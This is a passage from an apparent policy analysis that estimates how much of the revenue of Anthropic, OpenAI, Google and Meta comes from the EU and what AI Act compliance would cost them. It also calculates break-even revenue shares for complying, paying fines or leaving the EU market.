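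The other measure counts only the revenue that would not exist without AI. This is the right measure for leverage, but nobody outside the companies can observe it. For example, Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, reports that Google's paid search clicks rose 8% from a year earlier and the average price of a click rose 4%, which together account for the 12% growth in search revenue. AI could have increased clicks by encouraging people to search more, and raised prices by matching ads to people better, but a stronger economy or a weaker dollar could also have produced these gains.

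Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, said that AI Mode, the chatbot version of Google's search page, had passed a billion monthly users and was increasing the number of searches. He has an interest in crediting AI, because Alphabet is asking its shareholders to pay for enormous data centres. He also said that search use reached a record during the football World Cup, which had nothing to do with AI.

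A simple assumption is that AI produced between a quarter and three-quarters of the past year's growth in Google's and Meta's advertising revenue. Google's advertising revenue was $10.3 billion higher in the second quarter of 2026 than a year before, or $41 billion at an annual rate, so AI would account for $10–31 billion. Meta's revenue, almost all of it from advertising, grew by $13.4 billion in the third quarter, or $53 billion at an annual rate, so AI would account for $13–40 billion. Multiplying each range by the EU's share of that company's revenue gives an estimate of the EU's part.

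| Layer, yearly pace in 2026 | Google, worldwide | Google, EU | Meta, worldwide | Meta, EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI sold directly | $10–33 billion | $1–5 billion | $0–2 billion | $0–0.3 billion |
| Advertising revenue added by AI | $10–31 billion | $2–6 billion | $13–40 billion | $2–7 billion |
| Everything else | $415–459 billion | $67–88 billion | $216–245 billion | $32–43 billion |
| Whole company | $479 billion | $78–91 billion | $258 billion | $39–45 billion |

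Only the worldwide totals in the bottom row come directly from company accounts, and they are one quarter's revenue multiplied by four. All the figures in the first two rows depend on assumptions.

The advertising row could be much too low. It counts only one year of growth, ignoring earlier gains from AI, and it assumes that if Google had no new AI, its rivals wouldn't improve either. If Google had to offer Europeans a search engine without AI while ChatGPT kept improving, people might leave, and Google could lose far more than last year's growth. Google's search revenue in the EU is probably $40–50 billion a year, so losing a tenth of it would cost $4–5 billion, about as much as the highest estimate of Google's direct AI sales there.

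### How a dispute over AI could reach the rest of the business

In a dispute with the EU over its models, Anthropic risks at most its European AI revenue, plus a fine. Google and Meta could also lose part of their other EU revenue, which is at least six times their EU AI revenue for Google and at least four times for Meta.

The EU's most direct leverage is its power to fine. If the Commission counts the whole group's turnover, the AI Act's maximum fine of 3% of turnover would be $12.1 billion for Alphabet and $6 billion for Meta, based on 2025 revenue. Meta's operating income in the third quarter of 2026 was $13 billion, so its maximum fine would equal nearly half of that quarter's operating income.

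| Company | Yearly EU revenue from AI sold directly | Largest fine, on 2025 turnover |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $2.8–4.9 billion | $0.14 billion |
| Google | $1–5 billion | $12.1 billion |
| Meta | $0–0.3 billion | $6.0 billion |

Anthropic's largest possible fine is so low because the law bases it on revenue from the previous financial year, and Anthropic has grown very fast since then. From January 2027 it will be based on 2026 revenue, which had already passed $33 billion by September, so the maximum will be at least $1 billion. That would still be well below what Anthropic earns in the EU in a year. Google's largest possible fine is more than twice the highest estimate of what it earns from selling AI there.

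Google has paid fines on this scale before. It paid $5.2 billion this year over Android, its phone operating system, and took a $1 billion charge for two fines under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on the largest online platforms, as Rijo reports from Alphabet's accounts. It appealed those two in October. The Commission imposed the Android fine in 2018, so a company may wait eight years to pay. By then the fine may be small relative to its revenue, as Alphabet's has roughly tripled since 2018.

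A dispute over one model can also affect other products that use it. Google uses Gemini in its search page, office software and cloud services. If the Commission asked Google to withdraw a Gemini model, Google would have to remove or replace it in all of these products in Europe. But the Commission's power covers only the model, and Google could keep running its search engine without it. The search revenue at risk is therefore the part that AI adds, which is much less than the total.

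The Commission also enforces several other laws against these companies that can directly affect their core business. In July 2025, Meta warned investors that the Commission might demand changes to how it personalises ads, which could have a "significant negative impact on our European revenue" within months (Meta, 2025). Meta's European revenue then rose 21% over the full year, almost as fast as its worldwide revenue. Companies may overstate such risks to investors because they can get into legal trouble for omitting one. Still, executives with several open cases before the same regulator have some reason to avoid another.

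### Why holding back a model can be cheap

A large business outside AI can also reduce the EU's leverage. On the figures above, if Meta didn't release Muse in the EU, it would lose less than 1% of its EU revenue, and it would still sell ads on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Meta has already kept some models out of the EU, and it refused to sign the Code of Practice. Anthropic has no advertising business, so if it held a model back for long, it could lose much of its European revenue to competitors.

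The fine doesn't change this. With a turnover of $201 billion, Meta could face a large fine for selling a model in Europe and ignoring the rules, but the duties don't apply to a model it never releases in the EU. The EU therefore has more leverage over how Meta behaves once a model is on sale than over whether Meta sells it in Europe. Anthropic is in the opposite position, because its fine would be small but staying out of Europe would be costly.

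Meta may be able to keep its advertising out of such a dispute. The systems that choose which post or ad to show someone do one narrow job, so most of them probably don't count as general-purpose models. Much of the $2–7 billion that AI adds to Meta's EU advertising revenue would then fall outside the rules for frontier models, although other EU laws cover it. This would change if Meta started using models like Muse to choose posts and ads.

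Google would find it harder to withhold its models. It could delay its newest Gemini model in Europe for a few months and keep the previous one running, losing some of the $1–5 billion. Pichai said in July that Google was "supply constrained", so it could recover part of that loss by using the chips elsewhere. But withholding every new model for years would leave Europeans with an ageing search page, and Google earns most of its money from search. According to Rijo, Google plans to add AI agents to search next and to earn money from them later, which would increase the revenue it loses by withholding models.

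## Is Europe's share of AI revenue rising or falling?

European customers pay the frontier AI companies far more each year, but Europe's share of the companies' revenue has probably changed little. Anthropic's European share seems to have risen slightly in 2025, though there are some reasons to suspect it has fallen since.

A company's European revenue in dollars shows how large a compliance bill those sales could cover, while Europe's share of its total revenue shows how much losing those sales would hurt the company.

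### What ninefold growth does to a share

When Anthropic (2025) announced new offices in Paris and Munich that November, it said EMEA had become its fastest-growing region, with run-rate revenue up more than ninefold in a year. The number of EMEA customers spending at a rate above $100,000 a year had grown more than tenfold. Anthropic did not give its EMEA revenue in dollars, as Tech.eu's *Anthropic to open offices in Paris and Munich* pointed out.

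Anthropic as a whole was growing about as fast. Its run rate rose from about $1 billion in December 2024 to about $9 billion at the end of 2025, according to Patience. A region's share of revenue rises only if its revenue grows faster than the company's. The table assumes that EMEA started with 15% of revenue.

| EMEA's growth over the year | EMEA revenue at the start | EMEA revenue at the end | EMEA's share at the end |
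|---|---|---|---|
| 9 times | $150 million | $1.35 billion | 15% |
| 9.5 times | $150 million | $1.43 billion | 15.8% |
| 10 times | $150 million | $1.5 billion | 16.7% |

The last row is an upper limit, because a company that had grown tenfold would probably have said so. On these figures, EMEA added well over $1 billion in annual sales, but its share rose by less than two percentage points.

EMEA's year ended in early November, while the worldwide figures run from December to December. At this pace revenue rises by about 20% a month, so a gap of a few weeks affects the comparison. If the whole company had grown only eightfold over EMEA's twelve months, a 15% EMEA share would have become 17%. It is also unclear whether Anthropic counted the United States as a region. If it compared EMEA only with its other foreign regions, American sales could have grown faster than EMEA's, and EMEA's share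 could have fallen.

Sacra estimates that Anthropic's run rate grew from $9 billion to $80 billion in the ten months to October 2026. EMEA revenue would have had to grow almost ninefold again, in less time, for the region to keep its share.

A block in June 2026 probably held back Europe's share that year. It cut off users and companies outside the United States from Anthropic's strongest models, according to the German news item *Anthropic-Sperre treibt Nachfrage nach KI außerhalb der USA* (2026). Worldwide sales were climbing steeply at the time, so even a short interruption abroad would have lowered the foreign share for that quarter.

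Europe's share of Anthropic's revenue, however, may be rising. The share from its five largest customers fell to 21% in the third quarter, which would have raised the foreign share slightly if most of them are American. Anthropic is also investing in European sales. Stanciuc (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports in *Anthropic and Hg reportedly plan AI consultancy for European firms* that Anthropic plans to back a consultancy with the private equity firm Hg. The consultancy would have offices in London and Berlin and place AI engineers inside client companies. Anthropic set up a similar American company earlier in the year, with $1.5 billion in planned investment.

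### OpenAI's growth in the region

In April 2026, OpenAI hired Emmanuel Marill from Airbnb as its first managing director for EMEA. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Poaches Airbnb Executive as First EMEA Managing Director* (2026) describes Europe as a key market for the company, where political concern about relying on American AI is mounting. Marketing Edge reports that weekly ChatGPT users in EMEA had risen 70% "since last year" and that business subscriptions there had risen sevenfold in the year to February.

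ChatGPT's weekly users worldwide doubled from 400 million to 800 million between February and October 2025 alone. The 70% rise in EMEA over roughly a year therefore suggests that the region's share of users stayed level or slipped.

The second figure is more encouraging for Europe, because OpenAI's total revenue only about tripled in a year. But business subscriptions may have grown just as fast in other regions, and a sevenfold rise from a small base can still add little revenue.

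Advertising could matter more than either. OpenAI is extending its test of ads in ChatGPT to France, Germany and Ireland, bringing it to ten countries, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI extends ad pilot to Europe in a race to drive revenues*. OpenAI aims to earn $2.4 billion from ads this year and more than $100 billion by 2030. For now, ads probably lower the EU share a little, since they started elsewhere. Later they should raise it, because ads earn money from free users, and Europe has many of them. Meta, which relies on advertising, gets an estimated 15–17% of its revenue from the EU. The 2030 goal is ambitious, though, and EMARKETER notes that as few as 0.91% of people click on ads in chatbots.

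### Signs of a stall

In October 2025, Deutsche Bank analysts found that spending on ChatGPT subscriptions had been flat for four months in Britain, Germany, France, Italy and Spain (Edwards, 2025, *OpenAI's 'flatlining' subs in Europe*). This is the clearest sign of trouble, though it is more than a year old. The analysts used payment records from outside financial institutions, and the five countries accounted for about 15% of ChatGPT's users. The Decoder's *ChatGPT paid subscriptions reportedly stall in Europe* suggests that free alternatives, such as Google's AI Mode, may have slowed growth.

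If that spending had stayed flat until the third quarter of 2026 while OpenAI's revenue nearly tripled, the spending's share of the total would have fallen by almost two-thirds. That seems unlikely, since four months is a short period and these were mostly summer months. The payment records also don't show whether subscriptions stalled in the United States, where the biggest providers keep fewer than half of their subscribers for a year, according to card data on 174 million consumers reported in *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI* (Lisa, 2026).

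Newer payment data are more favorable to Europe. The payments company Stripe compared 34 popular consumer AI tools and found that the EU's paid adoption rate was about 60% of the American rate, while Europeans who did pay spent at least as much each as Americans (Rama 2026, *Europe vs the US*). The EU has about a third more people than the United States, so its consumers would be spending roughly four-fifths as much in total as Americans do (0.6 × 450 million ÷ 340 million).

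If Americans still accounted for 38% of spending in ChatGPT's app, as in the 2025 app-store estimate, the EU would account for about 30%. That is probably too high. Stripe's data cover many tools besides ChatGPT and may miss subscriptions bought through phone app stores. Rama also warns that Europe's paying users may be unusually keen early adopters. Still, the result makes the upper half of the 12–20% range for OpenAI's consumer revenue look more likely than the lower half.

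### Slower forces

**Business adoption.** Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, found that 20% of EU businesses with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% a year earlier. The US Census Bureau's survey put American businesses at about 18% at the end of 2025. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the US survey includes firms with fewer than ten employees, but they don't suggest that Europe is far behind. Large EU businesses use AI much more than small ones, at 55% versus 17%, according to Eurostat figures cited in OpenAI's *The next chapter for AI in the EU* (2026).

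Adoption rates are a poor guide to revenue. A firm that uses a free chatbot to tidy up its emails counts the same as a bank that runs thousands of AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks by themselves. Usage charges brought in 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and agents use far more computing than conversations do. Hale (2026), in *'The EU's next chapter in AI is agentic'*, draws on OpenAI's own research to report that the use of agents is rising across Europe but is still some way behind other markets.

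OpenAI also says that people in the EU use 17% more of its models' "thinking capabilities" than people elsewhere. This is a measure of how much effort the models put into answers. The non-EU group includes many poorer countries, so the figure doesn't show that Europeans use the models as intensively as Americans.

**The shift to business sales.** Businesses that build products on someone else's model are some of the largest buyers of AI, and most of them are American. According to Rama, these American companies earn about seven times as much through Stripe as those in the EU, and fifteen times as much as British ones. That gives the EU about 12% of the three regions' total, and less once other countries are included. The US leads the EU mostly because it has about five times as many of these companies. The average American one is only about 50% larger.

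The EU's share of a frontier company's revenue will therefore tend to fall as the company relies more on these buyers. If consumers went from 60% to 40% of OpenAI's revenue, and the EU still accounted for 16% of consumer sales and 11% of business sales, the EU's overall share would drop only from 14% to 13%.

The EU's economy grows more slowly than the world's. If it grew 1.5% a year and the rest of the world grew 3%, its size relative to the rest would fall by 7% in five years. That alone would reduce an 11% share of revenue to a little over 10%.

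**Local suppliers.** European governments and companies have become more wary of depending on American AI, and Mistral, a French developer, presents itself as the European alternative. The block on Anthropic's models in June gave buyers a practical reason to consider it. The German item about the block describes a sudden jump in demand for suppliers outside the United States, but its summary gives no amounts, and worried customers may not sign contracts.

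Switching to a European model also has a drawback: according to Rama, none ranks in the top 20 of the main lists kept by Artificial Analysis or Epoch AI, two organisations that compare models. European buyers could instead run open-weight Chinese models on their own machines or with a local provider, which may be the bigger threat to American sales. If a tenth of EU spending on Anthropic's models moved to other suppliers, the EU's share of Anthropic's revenue would fall from 11% to 10%.

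### Two projections to 2031

The projections start from the middle estimates for 2026, 11% for Anthropic and 14% for OpenAI, and change three inputs, all of them assumptions. Growth that is the same in the EU and the rest of the world doesn't affect the EU's share, so the projections don't require a forecast of total sales.

| Input or result | Favourable to the EU | Unfavourable to the EU |
|---|---|---|
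| EU spending on AI per unit of output, relative to the rest of the world | Rises by half | Falls by a fifth |
| Economic growth, EU and rest of the world | 1.5% and 3% a year | 1.5% and 3% a year |
| EU spending that moves from American to other suppliers | 5% | 25% |
| Anthropic's EU share in 2031 | 14% | 6% |
| OpenAI's EU share in 2031 | 18% | 8% |

In the favourable case, EU sales grow by a factor of about 1.33 (1.5 × 0.93 × 0.95) relative to sales elsewhere. Of every $100 Anthropic earns now, $11 comes from the EU and $89 from elsewhere. The $11 becomes $14.60, which is 14% of the new total of $103.60. The unfavourable case uses the same calculation with a factor of 0.56.

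The EU's share would rise by half if paid adoption there went from 60% to 90% of the American rate and business spending followed. That is possible in five years, but European companies would also have to close the gap in agent use. In the unfavourable case, a quarter of EU spending would move away from American models. That is hard to imagine while those models are clearly better, unless Washington repeatedly cuts off foreign customers. The share is more likely to stay close to today's level, perhaps 9 to 12% for Anthropic.

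Advertising would make the decline smaller for OpenAI. If ads supplied a quarter of its revenue in 2031 and the EU accounted for 16% of that ad revenue, about the same share as at Meta, the EU's share of OpenAI's total revenue in the unfavourable case would be 10% instead of 8%.

EU sales can become much larger even if the EU's share of revenue falls. If Anthropic's worldwide revenue grew fivefold from October's pace, to $400 billion a year, its EU revenue would be about $56 billion in the favourable case and $26 billion in the unfavourable one, compared with about $9 billion now.

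## What does compliance cost, and what revenue share would pay for it?

If the EU's rules for general-purpose models cost Anthropic $100 million a year, the company would need to make only about 0.3% of its sales in the EU to cover the expense, and it probably makes 8 to 14% there. That expense alone therefore gives Anthropic no reason to leave. That would change if the rules also slowed down its products in the rest of the world, because even a modest loss of worldwide sales would cost far more than compliance.

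### Published cost estimates

Nobody appears to have published a cost estimate for the final Code of Practice. The most detailed estimate for general-purpose models, *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) by the AI policy non-profit The Future Society, predates the Code by a year and a half. It covers the European Parliament's proposed draft of the AI Act, the strictest version then under negotiation, and is based on public data, expert interviews and the cost of similar checks on cars and medical devices.

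| Item | How The Future Society priced it | Cost for a model trained with 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Internal evaluations | Five extra staff for just over five months, at San Francisco salaries of €200,000 to €425,000 a year | €644,000 |
| Outside evaluations | Experts at $3,000 a day over three months, staff to support them, and a 90% chance of needing a second round | €410,000 |
| Documentation and quality management | A flat sum adapted from the Commission's 2021 estimate for high-risk systems | €360,000 |
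| Total | | €1.4 million |

That total is 0.07% of the €2 billion that The Future Society estimated such a model would cost to build. For a model trained with a hundredth of the computation, the share is 1.34%, because the model costs far less to build but compliance costs only about 40% less. A company that released ten of the largest models in a year would spend about $15 million on compliance.

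The estimate rightly covers only work beyond the testing companies already did, but it leaves out the copyright policy, the protection of model weights, incident reports and most legal advice. The Future Society used the result to argue for stricter rules, so it had a reason to want a low estimate, although several of its assumptions, such as those about salaries, raise the cost.

The Commission's own figures cover the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, not the duties of model providers. Its 2021 impact assessment, which predates the Act's rules for general-purpose models, put the cost at up to €100–500 million a year for all providers together, plus about €100 million for verification. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) updated this with a survey of companies that had promised to follow parts of the Act early.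 From 44 responses, officials estimated that costs would rise by about 34% if companies had to comply before technical standards were ready. Their table of savings has no line for model providers' duties.

*Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites estimates that compliance can cost up to €400,000 for some AI systems and models, and can add up to 17% to development costs. For The Future Society's €2 billion model, 17% would be about €340 million, or 240 times the organisation's own estimate. Applying such a percentage to frontier models makes little sense, because using ten times as many chips doesn't require ten times as much documentation.

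Will Rinehart, a critic of New York's RAISE Act for frontier models, asked leading language models to read an early version of the bill and estimate the hours needed to comply (*Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, 2025). Their estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours for the first year and from 280 to 1,600 for each year after that. Even at $250 an hour, the first year would cost about $0.7 million at most. Guesses by language models are weak evidence of what a company would spend, and Rinehart thinks official projections of this kind tend to be too low.

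### Why the real cost could be much higher

Official forecasts of compliance costs for another EU law, the Digital Markets Act, turned out to be far too low. The Commission expected the law to cost the platforms it covers about €10 million a year in total. *The Digital Markets Act as an EU Digital Tax* (Barczentewicz, 2025) collects what the companies said at workshops after the law began to apply. Amazon's representatives put its costs "multiple orders of magnitude" above the forecast. Meta reported that more than 11,000 employees had spent nearly 600,000 engineering hours on the law over two years. Google reported that about 3,000 people had worked full-time for two years on a single provision.

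At $400,000 per engineer, Meta's hours come to about $60 million a year and Google's staff to about $1.2 billion. The wide gap suggests that the companies counted differently. They also had an interest in high numbers, which nobody appears to have audited. Barczentewicz shares their view of the law and calls it a hidden tax on American firms. Even so, Meta's figure alone is several times the Commission's forecast for all the companies combined.

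The Digital Markets Act makes companies redesign products, while the AI Act's model duties mostly require tests and documents, so the overrun should be smaller. Dealing with the regulator could take a similar amount of work, though. Google told the workshops that in one year it had held more than 50 meetings with the Commission, answered more than 55 requests for information and made over 105 submissions. The Commission has already begun sending information requests to AI companies, with more than 30 receiving them in August 2026 (Borak, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, 2026). The AI Office's private technical talks with companies may also intensify now that it has enforcement powers, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

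The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, estimates that EU digital rules directly cost American companies $2.2 billion a year, of which the Digital Markets Act accounts for about $1 billion (*New Study Finds EU Digital Regulations Cost U.S. Companies*, 2025). It puts the typical company's cost at $430 million a year (*Costs to U.S. Companies from EU Digital Regulation*). That figure covers several laws, so it can serve as a ceiling for the cost of the AI Act's model rules, which should be much lower.

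### What the EU adds to existing duties

Only the cost of the extra work that the EU requires affects a company's decision to leave, because a company that left would still test its models and would still have to follow American state laws.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, applies most of its duties to companies with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year and to models trained with more than 10^26 operations (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). These companies must publish a safety framework, review it every year, and publish a report on a model's capabilities and risks before releasing or modifying it (Brookings, *What is California's AI safety law*). New York amended its RAISE Act in 2026 to bring it closer to California's law, and enforcement starts in January 2027 (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*).

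| Task | What companies already do or must do in the US | What the EU adds |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Publish one and review it yearly (SB 53) | Cover harmful manipulation as well, and send the framework to the AI Office |
| Report on each model | Publish a summary of capabilities and risks (SB 53) | Send a more detailed report to the AI Office, usually with results from outside evaluators |
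| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days in California, or 24 hours if danger is imminent; within 72 hours in New York | Report to another regulator, with deadlines that depend on severity |
| Documentation | Keep technical records for their own use | Fill in a standard form, and inform companies that build on the model |
| Training data | Defend copyright lawsuits | Respect European opt-outs and publish a summary of the data |
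| Contact with the regulator | Answer state authorities | Appoint a representative in the EU, notify the Commission of models with systemic risk and answer its requests |

The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) lists New York's reporting deadline as 72 hours, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that both California and the EU's Code set deadlines by severity. A company with staff on call to meet New York's deadline could probably handle the European reports at little extra cost.

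Companies' policies overlap with the Code even more than the state laws do. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, from Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, compares a draft of the Code's safety measures with companies' published documents. For most of the measures, it found relevant passages from at least five companies. The paper warns that this doesn't show legal compliance, and a promise in a policy document doesn't prove that the company keeps it. A legal duty also stops companies from dropping a practice when it becomes inconvenient, and staff budgets don't capture that loss of flexibility.

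The EU's threshold of 10^25 operations is a tenth of California's. The Carnegie Endowment reported in October 2025 that only a few models were thought to exceed California's threshold. A model between the two needs a full set of EU documents but falls outside most of SB 53, the California law. If companies release many models of this size, they will do more of their compliance work for the EU alone.

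How much of the compliance cost is due to the EU also depends on how a company prepares its documents. *The EU's Real AI Leverage* (Christoph, 2026) describes the choice between preparing documents for Europe alone and preparing one set that regulators elsewhere would also accept. If New York, California or Britain accepted the same report, a company leaving the EU would save little by dropping it.

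A compliance cost of $100 million a year looks like a high estimate. It would cover 100 full-time staff at $500,000 each, The Future Society's figure of $15 million for ten large models, and $35 million for lawyers, copyright work and extra security. A company that reused most of its American documents might spend a third as much.

### The break-even share

The break-even share is the EU share of revenue at which a company earns the same whether it stays or leaves. Four quantities matter:

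- R is the company's yearly worldwide revenue.
- m is its contribution margin, the fraction of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers.
- C is the yearly cost of complying with EU rules.
- g is the fraction of worldwide revenue the company loses if EU rules slow or change its product everywhere.

If the company stays and complies, it earns mR(1 − g) − C. If it leaves, it earns mR(1 − s), where s is the EU share. These are equal when

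s* = C/(mR) + g

A company whose EU share of revenue is above s* earns more by staying in the EU. In the table, Anthropic pays $100 million a year to comply and keeps half of each dollar of revenue. The $67.8 billion in the last row is its third-quarter revenue of $16.956 billion multiplied by four.

| Anthropic's yearly revenue | Break-even share, no worldwide loss (g = 0) | With 2% of worldwide revenue lost | With 10% lost |
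|---|---|---|---|
| $386 million (2024) | 52% | 54% | 62% |
| $4.585 billion (2025) | 4.4% | 6.4% | 14.4% |
| $67.8 billion (pace of the third quarter of 2026) | 0.3% | 2.3% | 10.3% |

The duties didn't apply in 2024, but the first row shows what the same costs would mean for a company of that size. To break even, it would need to make more than half of its sales in the EU, and few American start-ups do. But a small company would release fewer models and hire fewer lawyers. If it spent $15 million instead of $100 million, its break-even share would be about 8%.

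A company that gets 11% of its revenue from the EU and spends $100 million on compliance covers that cost once its worldwide revenue passes about $1.8 billion a year. Anthropic passed that level in 2025, and every frontier company that sells AI on a large scale is now well above it.

For OpenAI, at $50 billion a year and the same assumed margin, the break-even share is 0.4%. For Google, it is between 0.6% and 2% if only the $10–33 billion a year from direct AI sales counts. Meta sells so little AI that its break-even share is 10% with direct AI sales of $2 billion worldwide, and 20% with $1 billion. Meta probably gets 15–17% of its revenue from the EU, so on direct sales alone it is the only one of the four for which the paperwork could cost more than the European market brings in.

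### When the rules slow the product everywhere

At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic would lose about $680 million a year in contribution if its worldwide revenue fell by 2%, nearly seven times the assumed cost of the paperwork. A 10% fall would cost it $3.4 billion and put the break-even EU share of revenue at 10.3%, which is within the estimated range for Anthropic's actual share.

An example shows how long a delay these percentages represent. Suppose each year's new model adds 30% to a company's sales from the day it launches. If EU rules delayed the launch worldwide by four weeks, the company would lose 30% of four weeks' sales, or about 2.3% of a year's revenue. A 10% loss would require a delay of about four months.

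A company can usually avoid this by launching late only in Europe. In the same example, a four-week delay confined to the EU would cost 2.3% of EU revenue, which at an 11% share is about 0.25% of worldwide revenue. A sensible company would choose the EU-only delay, so g is likely to be large only for changes that a company can't confine to one region.

The copyright policy could reduce revenue outside Europe, because it affects what goes into the model during training. If leaving out European works made a model noticeably worse, it would be worse for American customers too. The same could happen if the Commission demanded that a company reduce a dangerous capability in the model itself because a filter for European users would not be enough. No one seems to have measured how much revenue either requirement would cost.

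The cost of compliance also depends on what competitors do. If every leading company follows the same rule, customers unhappy with a slightly weaker or later model have few better alternatives, so each company loses little. But if one strong rival skips Europe and ships without the changes elsewhere, the others could lose a lot. The EU therefore has more influence over the industry when all the main companies want to sell there.

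A loss of 2% would also be smaller than some that Anthropic accepts by choice. According to Sacra, the company estimated that price cuts lowered its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026, which is about 3.5% of third-quarter sales. But Anthropic expected the cuts to increase use of its models, whereas a regulatory delay has no such benefit.

The value of g could even be negative. The Future Society argues that compliance improves a company's reputation and its access to business customers. If documented testing persuaded cautious banks and hospitals anywhere in the world to buy, the extra sales would cover part of the cost of compliance.

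### Paying the fine instead

A company can also stay in the EU, break the rules and pay the fines. The largest fine is 3% of worldwide turnover. If the Commission imposed it every year, staying would still be more profitable than leaving for any company whose EU profit exceeds 3% of its worldwide turnover. At a 50% profit margin, that means an EU revenue share above 6%.

The table compares Anthropic's options, assuming its turnover holds steady from year to year at the third-quarter pace and 11% of it comes from the EU.

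| Anthropic's choice | Yearly cost | As a share of worldwide contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Comply, with no effect outside Europe | $0.1 billion | 0.3% |
| Comply, and lose 2% of worldwide revenue | $0.8 billion | 2.3% |
| Break the rules and pay the largest fine every year | $2.0 billion | 6% |
| Comply, and lose 10% of worldwide revenue | $3.5 billion | 10.3% |
| Leave the EU, or lose access to it | $3.7 billion | 11% |

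If complying has no effect outside Europe, it is by far the cheapest choice, and a 5% chance of the largest fine is enough of a threat. If complying costs 2% of worldwide revenue, the chance of that fine has to reach 38% before complying is cheaper. If it costs 10%, even a certain fine isn't enough.

Losing the EU market would cost Anthropic nearly twice as much as the largest fine. A 21% chance of a year's exclusion would be enough to make a company accept a 2% loss of worldwide revenue, while the fine would need a 38% chance. Exclusion is also the only penalty in the table that exceeds the 10% loss, and only slightly. The power to withdraw a model is therefore a stronger threat than a fine to a company that depends on AI sales. But the Act's only sanction for ignoring a withdrawal request is another fine, so the threat works in full only if the company obeys or its customers and resellers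 stop buying from it.

Two features of the law make fines weaker than the table assumes. The European Commission bases the maximum fine on the previous year's turnover, so a company whose sales double every year faces at most 1.5% of its current sales. Staying in the EU is then more profitable than leaving if the EU provides more than 3% of the company's sales. The fine must also be proportionate to the nature, gravity and duration of the breach. Barczentewicz notes that the first fines under the Digital Markets Act, in April 2025, were €500 million for Apple and €200 million for Meta. Each was less than 0.2% of the company's worldwide sales, although that law allows fines of up to 10%. If the Commission fined Anthropic the same fraction of the maximum under the AI Act, the company would pay around $30 million at its present size, less than the assumed cost of complying.

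For Google and Meta, by contrast, the largest possible fines exceed what they earn from selling AI in the EU, so they would do better to withdraw those products than to keep paying fines. The threat of a fine can therefore be enough pressure on them without a withdrawal request.

### Which inputs decide the answer

The next table changes one input at a time for Anthropic and keeps the others at $100 million, 50%, zero worldwide loss and the third-quarter pace. With every input at these values, the break-even share is 0.3%.

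| Input | Favourable value | Break-even share | Unfavourable value | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of compliance (C) | $15 million | 0.04% | $1 billion | 2.9% |
| Worldwide revenue (R) | $80 billion | 0.25% | $4.585 billion | 4.4% |
| Contribution margin (m) | 60% | 0.25% | 30% | 0.5% |
| Worldwide revenue lost (g) | 0% | 0.3% | 10% | 10.3% |

Only the worldwide loss can raise the break-even share into the range of Anthropic's actual EU share. Even a $1 billion paperwork cost and a 30% margin give a break-even share of 4.9%. To reach 8%, the bottom of the range, the paperwork would have to cost about $2.7 billion a year, which is more than CCIA's estimate of the direct compliance cost of all EU digital rules for all American companies.

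The gross margin matters little for paperwork but a good deal for fines, and Anthropic's is uncertain. Before the public filing, PitchBook (2026), an investment-data company, estimated that it was about 44% in the second quarter. Sacra reports that computing and infrastructure cost $9.9 billion in the third quarter, against $17 billion in revenue, but this includes the cost of training new models, which Anthropic wouldn't save by dropping European customers.

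If all of that computing served customers, the margin would be 42% before resellers' fees. A 25% reseller fee on 47% of sales would take 12 points and leave about 30%. If half of the computing went to research, the margin would be about 59% after the same fees. The effective margin on European sales would be lower still if the company could use the chips that serve them for other customers.

A company with a 60% margin that paid the largest fine every year would still gain by staying in the EU if it earned more than 5% of its revenue there. With a 30% margin, it would need to earn more than 10% there, which is close to the middle of Anthropic's range. A thinner margin makes the European market worth less to the company, so leaving and complying both become more attractive compared with paying the fine.

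For a small company, revenue affects the break-even share more than any other input. Anthropic's break-even share fell from 52% to 0.3% between 2024 and late 2026 because its revenue grew, with no change in the law. A fixed cost that hardly affects Anthropic could therefore keep a start-up out of Europe, and CCIA's figure of $430 million per company is a poor guide to what a smaller developer could bear.

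### What the formula leaves out

Amazon and Google resell Anthropic's models and have large European businesses to protect. If they refused to offer a model that the Commission had found in breach, Anthropic would lose part of its EU sales before any request to withdraw the model. Their contracts may also require Anthropic to follow the law wherever they resell its models. Both would make defiance more expensive than the formula implies.

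Some revenue outside the EU depends on selling inside it. A New York bank with staff in Frankfurt would rather use one AI supplier than two. If leaving the EU also cost Anthropic 2% of its sales elsewhere, the break-even share would fall by about two percentage points, enough to cancel a 2% worldwide loss from complying. The formula also leaves out the money Anthropic would save by leaving, mainly on European offices and sales staff. If those cost $200 million a year, the break-even share would rise by 0.6 percentage points.

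Effects on reputation are harder to quantify. A public finding that a company broke safety rules could worry customers and governments outside Europe, especially if the company, like Anthropic, markets itself partly on safety. But a company that thinks a rule is unreasonable might gain support at home by resisting it. The US administration already treats some EU digital laws as trade barriers, as Barczentewicz describes.

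The formula also covers only one year at a time, but not all customers who leave come back. Suppose Anthropic left the EU for a year and then recovered only half of its European customers for the next two years. Even with no growth, it would lose 22% of a year's contribution, twice the 11% the formula gives. European sales are also likely to grow, which would increase the loss.

Waiting can also have some value, because EU rules change. The EU has already given companies more time to comply with its high-risk rules, and a company that expects a similar concession on models might delay launching a new product in Europe. That costs less than withdrawing a product that European customers already use every day.

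## When have technology companies complied, held products back or left?

None of the four frontier AI companies has left the EU over its rules. They have launched many products there late, usually by three to ten months, and Meta has withheld some models without giving an end date. The clearest exits happened elsewhere, in markets that supplied no more than about 6% of the departing company's revenue. Most of the European cases involved privacy or competition law, because the AI Act's duties for models have applied only since August 2025.

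### ChatGPT's month offline in Italy

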